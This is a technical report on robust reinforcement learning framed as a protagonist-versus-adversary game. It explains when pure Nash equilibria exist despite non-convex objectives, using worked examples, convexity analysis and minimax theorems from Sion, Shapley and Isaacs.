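# Non-convex objectives and missing pure Nash equilibria in robust reinforcement learning

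## What game does robust reinforcement learning play, and what is a pure equilibrium of it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Robust reinforcement learning aims for behaviour that still works when conditions differ from training, such as when a robot that learned to walk in a simulator meets a slippery floor, carries a heavier load, or reads a faulty sensor. A common way to get such behaviour is to train the agent against an opponent that is rewarded when the agent fails. This makes the problem a two-player game, and the natural solution of a game is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. An equilibrium may not exist, depending on the function the players compete over and on what counts as a single choice.

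### From one decision-maker to two

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it picks one action in each state, and stochastic if it picks a probability distribution over actions in each state and draws from it afresh at every visit. The return J is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t, so later rewards count for less.

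A single decision-maker who knows the transition probabilities gains nothing by acting randomly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the classical result that, with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any other policy, including those that use the whole history. This result no longer holds when the decision-maker faces an opponent.

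Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example of how a robust learner can choose differently from an ordinary one. An agent has two actions, and each leads either to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0. Action *b* reaches the good state with probability 0.7. Action *a* reaches it with a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. An ordinary learner that uses the midpoint, 0.75, values *a* at 7.5 and *b* at 7, so it picks *a*. A robust learner, which maximizes the worst-case value, picks *b* because *a* could be worth as little as 6. More data on the average outcome of *a* would not settle the disagreement, because the two learners maximize different quantities.

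The worst-case question in general form is

max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω).

Here θ denotes the parameters of the policy being trained (in deep reinforcement learning, the weights of a neural network), and ω denotes the opponent's parameters. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) named the two players the protagonist and the adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary loses whatever the protagonist gains. For a fixed θ, the inner minimum is the worst-case return Φ(θ), which the policy guarantees whatever the adversary does. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the protagonist commits first and the adversary replies knowing θ. This suits a policy that an engineer must deploy before knowing what conditions it will face.

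### What the adversary controls

In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, the adversary applies forces to a simulated robot, for instance to the foot of a one-legged hopper. The maximum force it may use determines how severe the worst case is. They use forces on the idea that errors in a simulator's friction or mass affect the robot much as extra forces would.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the action instead. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α, like a sudden shove. In the other, the robot always executes a mixture of the two actions, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the protagonist's choice and ā is the adversary's.

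An adversary can also falsify the protagonist's observations without changing the environment. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020), the policy acts on a false state while the environment transitions from the true one. The players then have different information, so *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which only one player observes the true state.

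The remaining targets are the reward function and the transition probabilities. In both cases, the modeller specifies a set of candidates, such as all transition probabilities within some distance of an estimate from data, and the adversary, often called Nature, picks the worst one. Grand-Clément finds uncertain rewards somewhat easier to handle because the return is linear in the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a much more complicated way. The categories overlap. Tessler and colleagues show that their takeover adversary is a special case of a Nature that picks rewards and transitions, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) formulates a single max-min problem in which the attacker may act on any component of the decision process.

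### Saddle points and the max-min inequality

A function f is convex if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v).

On the graph of a convex function, the straight line between any two points of the curve never dips below the curve. For a concave function, the line never rises above it. A valley is convex, a dome is concave, and a linear function is both. Convexity is useful because a point that is lowest among its neighbours is then lowest everywhere. Likewise, a point of a concave function that is highest among its neighbours is highest everywhere.

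A pure Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (θ*, ω*) such that

J(θ, ω*) ≤ J(θ*, ω*) ≤ J(θ*, ω) for every θ and every ω.

The left inequality means that the protagonist cannot raise the return by changing θ alone, and the right inequality means that the adversary cannot lower it by changing ω alone. A simple example is J = ω² − θ², which has a saddle point at (0, 0), where it is at a maximum in θ and a minimum in ω. If the inequalities hold only for θ near θ* and ω near ω*, the pair is a local equilibrium, and a player may still gain from a large change.

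When J is continuous, concave in θ and convex in ω, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, the minimax theorems of von Neumann and Sion guarantee a saddle point. The return in reinforcement learning is not in general concave in θ and convex in ω, so those theorems do not apply to it directly.

One inequality needs no assumption about shape. Take any θ and any ω. The worst that can happen to θ is no better than what happens to it against this particular ω, and this in turn is no better than the best possible reply to ω:

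min_ω′ J(θ, ω′) ≤ J(θ, ω) ≤ max_θ′ J(θ′, ω).

The left end does not depend on ω and the right end does not depend on θ. So the inequality survives when the protagonist picks the θ that makes the left end largest and the adversary picks the ω that makes the right end smallest:

max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω) ≤ min_ω max_θ J(θ, ω).

The left side is the max-min value, the best return the protagonist can guarantee when it commits first. The right side is the min-max value, the lowest return the adversary can hold the protagonist to when the adversary commits first. Moving second is never a disadvantage in such a game, because the second player knows the first player's choice.

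If a pure equilibrium (θ*, ω*) exists, the max-min and min-max values both equal J(θ*, ω*). The protagonist guarantees at least this return by playing θ*, so the max-min value is at least J(θ*, ω*). The adversary holds the return to at most this amount by playing ω*, so the min-max value is at most J(θ*, ω*). Since the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value, the two must be equal. A gap between them therefore rules out a pure equilibrium, whatever the sets. Grand-Clément also proves the converse for policies and transition probabilities when both sets are compact (closed and bounded). In that case, if the two values are equal, some pair of mutual best replies exists. The converse needs more care with neural networks because their weights are usually unbounded, so the players may approach a best choice without ever reaching it.

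The worked example with actions a and b has a pure equilibrium. If the protagonist plays b and Nature sets the success probability of a to 0.6, neither can improve, and both values equal 7. Since b never uses the success probability of a, every probability Nature could choose is equally bad for a protagonist who plays b. So 0.9 is also a worst-case reply to b, but (b, 0.9) is not an equilibrium because the protagonist would switch to a and collect 9. Grand-Clément notes that, in general, when an equilibrium exists, some worst-case reply to an optimal robust policy belongs to one, but not every worst-case reply does.

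### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game without a pure equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails. The protagonist receives 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Adversary shows heads | Adversary shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist shows heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Protagonist shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

If both players choose heads, the adversary does better by switching to tails. The protagonist then does better by switching to tails too, after which the adversary returns to heads, the protagonist follows, and the cycle repeats. In every cell of the table, one player gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The gap between the game's two values also shows this, since a protagonist that commits first can guarantee only −1, while an adversary that commits first can hold the protagonist only to +1, a difference of 2.

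Now suppose the protagonist shows heads with probability x and the adversary shows heads with probability y. The expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1). If either player shows heads with probability ½, the payoff is 0 whatever the other does. The pair (½, ½) is therefore an equilibrium with value 0, and it is the only one. It is a mixed Nash equilibrium, which means that the saddle-point inequalities hold for probability distributions over choices, even though no pair of single choices satisfies them here.

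The protagonist still has a best worst-case choice without randomising. Heads and tails both guarantee −1, so either one maximises Φ. The robust problem therefore has a solution here even though the game has no pure equilibrium, but that solution is worse than the 0 that a fair coin secures on average.

### Three meanings of "pure"

The word "pure" has three meanings in the literature on robust reinforcement learning, and the same game can have a pure equilibrium under one meaning but not under another.

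In game theory, a pure strategy involves no randomness. Garrido-Merchán translates "pure strategy" as a deterministic policy, which fixes one action in each state, and calls stochastic policies behavioural strategies. Tessler and colleagues note that a zero-sum game has a well-defined value over stochastic policies but not always over deterministic ones, so a pure equilibrium may not exist. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) states that the protagonist–adversary game has at least one Nash equilibrium when the states and actions are finite. This is true for stochastic policies, but matching pennies, which has one state and two actions per player, is a counterexample for deterministic ones.

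The second meaning takes a whole policy as the unit of choice. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state is then one point in the space of policies, and an equilibrium at that point is pure, although the behaviour is random. Grand-Clément works this way, with a pair made of one stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state) and one set of transition probabilities. A three-state example of his is matching pennies in disguise. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 does the reverse. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays nothing, and both lead back to the start. If the protagonist picks action 1 with probability x, the return is

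γ/(1 − γ²) · [xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front is about 4.74. Suppose first that Nature can only set p to 0 or 1. A deterministic policy guarantees zero, while the even stochastic policy, x = ½, guarantees about 2.37, the most any stationary policy can. But if Nature commits first, the protagonist gets the full 4.74. Because 2.37 and 4.74 differ, no pair of a stationary policy and a single p is an equilibrium. If Nature can choose any p between 0 and 1, x = p = ½ is an equilibrium with value 2.37, so the equilibrium requires intermediate choices for Nature as well as for the protagonist.

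The kind of policy the protagonist may use also matters. In the version where p is 0 or 1, Grand-Clément shows that a policy with memory can toss a coin once, see from the outcome which p Nature picked, and act correctly from then on, which guarantees a return of about 4.29. From here on, "policy" means a stationary policy unless stated otherwise.

The third meaning comes from deep learning, where an algorithm adjusts a vector of weights. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses "pure Nash equilibrium" for a single pair of parameter vectors (θ*, ω*), and "mixed" for a pair of probability distributions over such vectors. The paper's networks are deterministic, so a pure equilibrium in its setting involves no randomness, but the definition doesn't require deterministic networks.

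Matching pennies shows how much the choice of network can matter. Give each player a one-weight network that outputs the probability of heads through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−θ) for the protagonist and the same in ω for the adversary. The payoff becomes

J(θ, ω) = tanh(θ/2) · tanh(ω/2),

and (0, 0) is a saddle point, because J is zero whenever either weight is zero. So the game that is the textbook case of a missing pure equilibrium has one in parameter space. It has one although J, for any fixed ω other than 0, curves one way for negative θ and the other way for positive θ: the lack of a concave-convex shape removes the guarantee of an equilibrium without forbidding one. Now swap the protagonist's network for one that can output 0.3 or 0.7 and nothing between. The best it can guarantee is −0.4, an adversary with a fair coin still holds it to 0, and the pure equilibrium has gone.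 Deterministic networks, which can output only 0 or 1, are the extreme case.

A result about policies therefore does not automatically hold for network weights. Pinto and colleagues cite the equality of the max-min and min-max values for their game, in which both players use stochastic policies. But their algorithm alternates between updating the weights of two networks, and the equality over all policies does not establish whether any pair of weight settings for those networks is an equilibrium.

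In this report, "pure equilibrium" without a qualifier means a single pair of parameter vectors (θ*, ω*). An equilibrium "pure in policy space" is a single pair of policies, which may be stochastic. An equilibrium "in deterministic policies" also requires each policy to choose a fixed action in every state.

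## Is the objective non-convex in the protagonist and concave in the adversary?

Kamalaruban and colleagues describe J as "non-convex-concave in both θ and ω", which can be read in two ways. If "non" applies only to "convex", the objective is non-convex for one player and concave for the other. If it applies to "convex-concave" as a whole, the phrase means only that the objective lacks the shape that the minimax theorems require, and the condition may fail for either player.

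The paper uses "non-convex-concave" in the broader sense, applying it to both of its toy objectives, θ²ω² − θω and the negative of that function. In both, θ maximises and ω minimises. For a fixed non-zero value of the other variable, θ²ω² − θω is convex in each variable, which is the right shape for the minimiser ω but the wrong shape for the maximiser θ. Its negative is concave in each variable, which is the wrong shape for the adversary ω.

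In optimisation research, "nonconvex-concave" has a narrower meaning. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) studies a function f(x, y) that is nonconvex in x and concave in y, and minimises it over x while maximising it over y. *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) uses the same label in its title. Since x is the minimiser's variable, f is a loss. Robust reinforcement learning fits this form with f = −J, x = θ and y = ω, so a loss that is concave in ω corresponds to a return that is convex in ω. This is favourable for the adversary's side of the problem, because the adversary then minimises a convex function. If the return itself were concave in ω, the adversary would be minimising a concave function, whose minima lie at the edge of the set, and there may be several of them far apart.

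Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, call one of these problems "convex-nonconcave". They mean that the return is convex in the adversary and nonconcave in the protagonist. The loss is the negative of the return, so it is nonconvex in the protagonist and concave in the adversary.

The loss is almost always non-convex in the protagonist. Whether it is concave in the adversary depends on what the adversary controls.

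### The protagonist's side

Consider a task with two steps that pays 1 if the agent acts correctly at both and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. If the policy acts correctly with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, the return is

J = p₁p₂.

J is not concave in the policy. The policy (0, 0) earns 0 and (1, 1) earns 1, so concavity would require the policy halfway between them to earn at least 0.5, but it earns 0.25. J is not convex either, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both earn 0 and the policy halfway between them earns 0.25, when convexity would allow at most 0.

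J is linear in each of p₁ and p₂ when the other is fixed. It curves only when both change together, because improving at the second step is worth more when the agent gets past the first more often. Longer tasks depart further from concavity. With ten steps, the halfway policy earns about 0.001, while concavity would still require at least 0.5.

The same products appear in any decision process that runs for more than one step. Let L be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step, which are Σₐ π(a|s)P(s′|s, a) for a policy π and transition probabilities P. If r lists the expected one-step reward in each state, the returns from the various starting states are

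v = r + γLr + γ²L²r + … = (I − γL)⁻¹r.

The entries of L² contain products of two action probabilities, those of L³ contain products of three, and so on. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where J is not concave in the action probabilities. J is also not concave under a softmax, which turns one unrestricted number per action into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. Gradient ascent can still work because J has a property called gradient dominance, which under suitable conditions makes every stationary point optimal.

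The return can be non-concave even when the agent has few parameters to learn. In *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent has a set of ready-made controllers and learns only how much weight to give each, yet its return can be non-concave in those weights. Suppose that in the two-step task one controller always acts correctly and the other never does. An agent that chooses again at each step, picking the good controller with probability w, earns w², which is not concave. If it chose once and kept that controller for the whole episode, it would earn w, which is linear.

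### The adversary's side

Rewards are the easiest case. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The return is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards,

J = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a).

If the policy and transition probabilities are fixed, changing the rewards does not change where the agent goes. So μ stays constant and J is linear in r, which makes the loss nonconvex-concave in the sense used in optimisation.

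Zeng and colleagues apply this to reward poisoning. An attacker changes the reward function as little as possible so that a policy it chooses beats every other deterministic policy by a set margin. The learner sees only the altered rewards and guards against every original reward function that would have produced them. These reward functions form a convex set, and J is linear in them. That is half of what the proof of a pure equilibrium requires.

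J is also linear when the adversary picks weights over a fixed list of environments and a single draw at the start of each episode decides which one the agent faces. The return is then Σ wᵢJᵢ(θ), where Jᵢ is the return in environment i. The protagonist's problem is still hard. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard even with just two environments, each with weight ½, that differ in their transition probabilities, so no efficient general method is known.

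The linearity disappears if the adversary sets the transition probabilities directly. Suppose the protagonist always acts correctly in the two-step task, but slips with probability q₁ at the first step and q₂ at the second, and a slip ruins the attempt. Then

J = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

J is not convex in the slip probabilities, because it is 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) but 0.25 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most 0. An adversary with a total slip probability of 1 to divide between the two steps can guarantee failure by putting it all on either step, but if it splits the probability evenly, the protagonist succeeds a quarter of the time. The adversary therefore has two separate best replies, and J is higher between them. If each episode instead began with a random draw between a floor with slip probabilities (1, 0) and one with (0, 1), the protagonist would earn 0 whatever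 the odds of the draw, because each floor guarantees a slip at one of the steps.

One uncertain probability is enough to bend the return if the agent can revisit a state. In a case that follows from one of Grand-Clément's examples, an action succeeds with probability p, pays 1 and ends the task. If it fails, the agent stays where it is and tries again, with a discount factor of ½. The return v satisfies v = p + ½(1 − p)v, so

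v = 2p/(1 + p).

This is 0 at p = 0, 1 at p = 1 and about 0.67 at p = ½, so it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. Here the return is concave in the adversary's variable. This concavity causes no problem in this example, because v always rises with p, so the adversary picks the smallest p allowed.

The two players' difficulties look alike because, when the uncertainty set is rectangular, Nature's problem against a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process. Rectangular means that Nature chooses separately for each state. In Grand-Clément's formulation, this process has the same states and rewards of the opposite sign, and Nature's action in a state is its choice of transition probabilities there. Nature's choices in different states multiply together, just as the protagonist's do.

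Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, study the worst-case return Φ under uncertain transitions, with costs in place of rewards. They find that the worst-case cost is neither convex nor concave in the policy, and not differentiable, but that its negative curvature is bounded. For costs between 0 and 1 and A actions, adding (ℓ/2)‖π‖² makes it convex, where ℓ = 2γA/(1 − γ)³. With two actions and γ = 0.9, ℓ is 3,600, so the guarantee is loose for an agent that looks far ahead.

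An adversary that interferes with actions or observations has a policy of its own, and the same products appear. One adversary from Tessler and colleagues takes over with probability α. If it chooses the wrong action with probabilities y₁ and y₂ when it takes over in the two-step task, the return is J = (1 − αy₁)(1 − αy₂). With α = 0.1, J is 0.9 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.9025 halfway between them, so it is still not convex. The difference is only α²/4, so a weak adversary's problem over a short task is close to linear. Falsified observations give the slip formula again if each false reading triggers a wrong action. For two-player games with several states, *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) describes the objective as nonconvex-nonconcave even when both players adjust their action probabilities directly.

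Control over rewards and control over transitions are harmless separately but can cause trouble together, even within one step. Suppose an action leads to a new state with probability λ, and the reward for arriving there is 1 − λ. The expected reward is λ(1 − λ), which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. An adversary that chooses rewards and transitions jointly can face this shape whenever the reward depends on the next state. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst case for a fixed policy can then be NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is convex and the adversary chooses separately for each state.

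The same thing happens in a recent method for training language models on human preferences. In the standard version, one policy is trained to produce answers that beat an opposing policy's, and a fixed table of preference probabilities determines how often each answer wins. Penalties for diverging from a reference policy make the objective strictly concave for the first player and strictly convex for the second, so the game is convex-concave. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lets the adversary choose the preference probabilities as well. The win rate then contains products of the opposing policy and the preferences, so the adversary's problem is no longer convex in the two together. If the adversary solves for the opposing policy first, it still has to minimise a concave function of the preferences, because the objective is linear in the preferences for each opposing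 policy and the minimum of many linear functions is concave.

### The hidden linear structure

The formula J = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) is linear in μ as well as in r. If the protagonist could choose μ directly, its side of the problem would be linear too. It can do this when the transition probabilities are fixed. A non-negative μ is achievable exactly when, for every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) μ(s, a),

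where p₀ is the starting distribution and the sum on the right runs over all states s and actions a. In words, the time spent in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These are linear conditions, so the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy.

In the two-step task, suppose a wrong first action ends the attempt. Let m₁ be the frequency of correct first actions and m₂ the frequency of correct second actions. Then m₁ = p₁, m₂ = p₁p₂ and J = m₂. The policies (p₁, p₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) have occupancies (m₁, m₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 1). The midpoint of those occupancies is (½, ½), which corresponds to p₁ = ½ and p₂ = m₂/m₁ = 1 and gives J = 0.5. Averaging the action probabilities gave p₁ = p₂ = ½ and J = 0.25. Averaging occupancies gives a higher value because it weights each policy's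 behaviour in a state by how often that policy reaches the state. The policy (0, 0) never reaches the second step, so its p₂ does not affect the result.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) calls this structure hidden convexity, meaning that a function is non-convex in the variables a player controls but convex after a change of variables. In reinforcement learning, the change of variables is not really hidden, because we can compute the occupancy measure.

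Occupancy measures are less useful against an adversary that controls transitions. The transition probabilities P appear in the flow conditions, so when the adversary changes P, it also changes the set of occupancy measures available to the protagonist. Grand-Clément therefore uses occupancy measures for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain transitions.

### What neural networks change

Averaging two sets of network weights does not generally average their occupancy measures, and the network may be unable to produce the average at all. Suppose a small network cannot distinguish the two steps, so p₁ = p₂ = p. It can then reach only the occupancies on the curve (p, p²), which excludes (½, ½), the midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The return is p², which is convex in p, whereas the protagonist's problem requires a concave return.

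If rewards are bounded and the weights may be any real numbers, J also cannot be concave in θ unless it is constant in θ. Bounded rewards keep the return between two fixed limits. If J were concave in θ and not constant, there would be two weight vectors u and v with J(u) > J(v). Along the straight line from u through v, each further step of the same length would lower J by at least J(u) − J(v), so J would eventually fall below the lower limit, which is a contradiction. The same argument applied to −J shows that J cannot be convex in a neural adversary's weights ω unless it is constant in ω. Restricting the weights to a bounded set removes the contradiction, but it gives no reason to expect J to be concave in θ or convex in ω.

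Continuous actions add another source of non-convexity. In a one-step task where the policy outputs the number θ and the adversary outputs ω, J is the reward function, which can have any shape. The toy objectives of Kamalaruban and colleagues are tasks of this kind.

Large networks can retain a property weaker than concavity. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any two weight settings that earn at least a given return are joined by a path along which the return never drops below that level. Concavity would require the straight line between the two settings to be such a path. The proof requires a first layer at least twice as wide as the number of states, with each later layer narrower than the one before. A task with 10,000 states would need at least 20,000 units in the first layer, and they acknowledge that such networks are impractical for large problems.

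The table lists the shape of the return J, so "concave" is favourable for the protagonist, "convex" for the adversary, and "linear" for both. "Not concave" and "not convex" mean that the property fails in general, although particular tasks may have it. The last column gives the label used in optimisation for the loss −J.

| What the adversary controls | J in the protagonist's choice | J in the adversary's choice | Label for the loss |
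|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities in a one-step game with finitely many actions | Linear | Linear | Convex-concave |
| Rewards | Not concave in action probabilities; linear in the occupancy measure | Linear | Nonconvex-concave |
| Rewards, against a neural protagonist | Not concave in the weights | Linear | Nonconvex-concave |
| Weights over fixed environments, with one draw per episode | Not concave | Linear | Nonconvex-concave |
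| Transition probabilities | Not concave | Not convex | Nonconvex-nonconcave |
| Transitions together with rewards that depend on the next state | Not concave | Not convex, even over one step | Nonconvex-nonconcave |
| Actions or observations over several steps, through action or misreporting probabilities | Not concave | Not convex | Nonconvex-nonconcave |
| Actions, forces or observations, with neural networks for both players | Not concave in the weights | Not convex in the weights | Nonconvex-nonconcave |
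| Opposing answers in the preference game, with fixed preferences | Strictly concave | Strictly convex | Convex-concave |
| Opposing answers and preferences together | Strictly concave | Not convex | Convex-nonconcave |

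## Which robust reinforcement learning games have a pure equilibrium?

Several families of robust reinforcement learning games have an equilibrium that is pure in policy space, even though the return is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the adversary's choice. Most of the existence proofs build this equilibrium from single steps of the game, where the usual minimax theorems often apply even though they do not apply to the game as a whole.

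### Sion's theorem

Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 asks for less than concavity and convexity. Let X and Y be convex sets, with Y compact, and let f(x, y) be continuous. Suppose that for every y and every level c, the points x with f(x, y) ≥ c form a convex set. Suppose also that for every x and every c, the points y with f(x, y) ≤ c form a convex set. Then

sup_x min_y f(x, y) = min_y sup_x f(x, y).

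Here sup is the least upper bound, which f may approach without reaching. If X is also compact, f reaches it and a saddle point exists.

Sion's theorem requires the return to be quasi-concave in x and quasi-convex in y. The return p₁p₂ of the two-step task is not concave, but it is quasi-concave, because the pairs with p₁p₂ ≥ c lie above a hyperbola and form a convex region. So the theorem covers some returns that are not concave.

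Many returns are not even quasi-concave in the policy. Suppose an agent enters either a left or a right room, and each room has one correct action, which gives a reward of 1. Policy A always goes left and acts correctly there, but would act wrongly in the right room. Policy B does the reverse. Both have a return of 1. The policy halfway between them enters each room half the time and acts correctly half the time, so its return is 0.5. Grand-Clément notes that the return also need not be quasi-convex in the transition probabilities, so Sion's theorem does not directly apply to robust problems with uncertain transitions.

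### Shapley's theorem

In a zero-sum Markov game, both players act in every state, and their actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that such a game has an equilibrium in stationary stochastic policies if it has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

Suppose we already knew the value v(s′) of continuing from each state s′. The players in state s would then face an ordinary table of payoffs, with the entry for actions a and b equal to

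r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a, b) v(s′).

The expected payoff is linear in each player's action probabilities, so this one-step game has a value and an equilibrium. We replace v(s) by that value in every state and repeat. If two guesses for v differ by at most δ, every entry of the tables differs by at most γδ, and so do the new values. Since γ is below 1, the guesses converge to a single v*. In each state, each player then uses its equilibrium mixture from the table for v*. Against these mixtures, the other player can't gain by changing its action at any single step, and in a discounted decision process this means it can't gain by changing its policy. Tessler and colleagues use the same fixed point for their action-robust games.

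A two-step version of matching pennies illustrates the theorem for a return that is not convex-concave. The protagonist earns 1 if the coins match at both steps and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin at each step, so a match at the first step is worth ½ and the whole game is worth ¼. If the protagonist instead always showed heads, the return would be y₁y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the adversary's probabilities of heads at the two steps. This is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but ¼ at their midpoint, so the return is not even quasi-convex in the adversary's probabilities. It is also not concave in the protagonist's probabilities. The fair coins are still an equilibrium because a player who tosses them fixes the return at ¼ whatever the other does.

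Non-convexity alone therefore does not remove the equilibrium. The objective in these games is non-convex because it multiplies choices made in different states, and Shapley's argument does not require optimising over those products. The argument does require that each player can choose its action probabilities freely in every state, which a neural network with shared weights may not allow.

### Continuous time

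Robots move in continuous time, and the corresponding theory is that of differential games. The state x changes at a rate f(x, u, v), where u is the protagonist's control and v the adversary's, and the protagonist earns reward at a rate ℓ(x, u, v). Isaacs's condition requires that, for every state x and every vector g,

max_u min_v [ℓ(x, u, v) + g · f(x, u, v)] = min_v max_u [ℓ(x, u, v) + g · f(x, u, v)].

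The vector g is the slope of the value function, so the bracketed expression is the instantaneous reward plus the rate at which the state's value increases. The condition requires the one-step game to have a value when the step is infinitely short. If it holds, the whole game also has a value under standard regularity assumptions.

Suppose u and v can each be only −1 or 1, and there is no running reward. If the state moves at speed u − v, both sides of the condition equal 0. If it moves at speed uv, the left side is −|g| and the right side is |g|, which is matching pennies again. The condition always holds when each player contributes a separate term. Forces add in the equations of motion, so the condition holds for an adversary that pushes a robot whenever the reward also splits into separate terms or depends only on the state.

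When time steps have finite length, additive forces no longer guarantee a pure equilibrium. Suppose a step of length δ leads to position δ(u − v), and position x is worth x² to the protagonist. The protagonist gets 0 if it commits first and 4δ² if the adversary does. A unit of time contains 1/δ steps, so gaps of this size add up to only about 4δ. A simulator with short steps can therefore come close to a game with a value, even if no single step has a pure equilibrium.

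When Isaacs's condition fails, a differential game can still have a value if the players randomise. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) credits Buckdahn, Li, Quincampoix and others with proving this for a suitable class of mixed strategies.

### Uncertainty that is separate for each state

In a robust Markov decision process, Nature picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. The kind of equilibrium that exists depends on how freely Nature can combine its choices.

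Nature is least restricted when the uncertainty set is separate for each state-action pair. The worst distribution Nature can choose after action *a* in state *s* is the one with the lowest expected continuation value, whatever probability the policy gives to *a*, so Nature gains nothing by seeing the policy first. Grand-Clément proves that an equilibrium in deterministic policies exists whenever such a set is compact, even if it is not convex. The introductory example with actions *a* and *b* has such a set.

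If the uncertainty set is separate for each state but couples the actions within a state, the protagonist may need to randomise. For example, a game might have one state and one step, with reward p for action 1 and 1 − p for action 2, where Nature chooses p between 0 and 1. A deterministic policy guarantees only 0, because Nature can reduce the chosen action's reward to 0. Choosing each action with probability ½ gives an expected reward of ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p. This policy and p = ½ form an equilibrium. No equilibrium in deterministic policies exists, because for any p the better action gives at least 0.5, which is more than a deterministic policy can guarantee.

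If Nature could choose the two rewards separately, it would set both to 0. Every policy would then guarantee a reward of only 0, so a deterministic policy would be as good as any other.

Grand-Clément's main theorem covers uncertain transitions that can vary independently in each state. If the set of possible transitions is also compact and convex, an equilibrium exists in stationary policies, and a policy with memory cannot guarantee a higher payoff. One of his proofs holds the continuation values fixed, which makes the payoff of a single step linear in each player's choice. It then applies Sion's theorem to that step and combines the steps as Shapley did.

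Another of Grand-Clément's proofs follows John Nash's original argument, which shows that some pair of choices are best replies to each other. That argument requires each player's best replies to form a convex set. In the two-room example they do not, because policies A and B are both optimal from the starting state but the policy halfway between them is not. Grand-Clément avoids this problem by keeping only the policies that are optimal from every state. In the example, these policies act correctly in both rooms and may split between left and right in any proportion, so they form a convex set.

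He also shows that, in each state, some optimal policy mixes at most one more action than the number of dimensions in which Nature can vary that state's transitions. With one uncertain parameter per state, the policy therefore needs to mix at most two actions in each state.

The equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. In the retry task of the previous section, an action succeeded with probability p and gave a reward of 1, and the discount factor was ½. Grand-Clément finds that if a second action is added that succeeds with probability 1 − p and gives a reward of 2, the best robust policy picks the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Nature's equilibrium choice of p is also √3 − 1, and the value is about 0.85.

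Convexity matters when actions share a parameter. In the earlier three-state example, restricting p to 0 and 1 removed the equilibrium. Grand-Clément shows that adding the intermediate values never changes what a stationary policy can guarantee, because one of Nature's original choices is always a best reply to a fixed policy. The extra values help Nature only when it commits first, so the gap in that example comes entirely from Nature's inability to choose an intermediate value.

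### Robust games with more than one player

Robust Markov games add uncertainty about the transition probabilities to a game with several players. Whether they keep Shapley's structure depends on which player Nature's choice of transitions favors.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-player game over a fixed number of steps in which the first player guards against the worst opponent and the worst transitions at once. Nature chooses the transitions separately for each state and each pair of actions, within a given total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of the training environment. The paper proves that the max-min and min-max values are equal. Nature helps the opponent, but each step is still a payoff table, whose entries are the worst Nature can produce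 for the first player.

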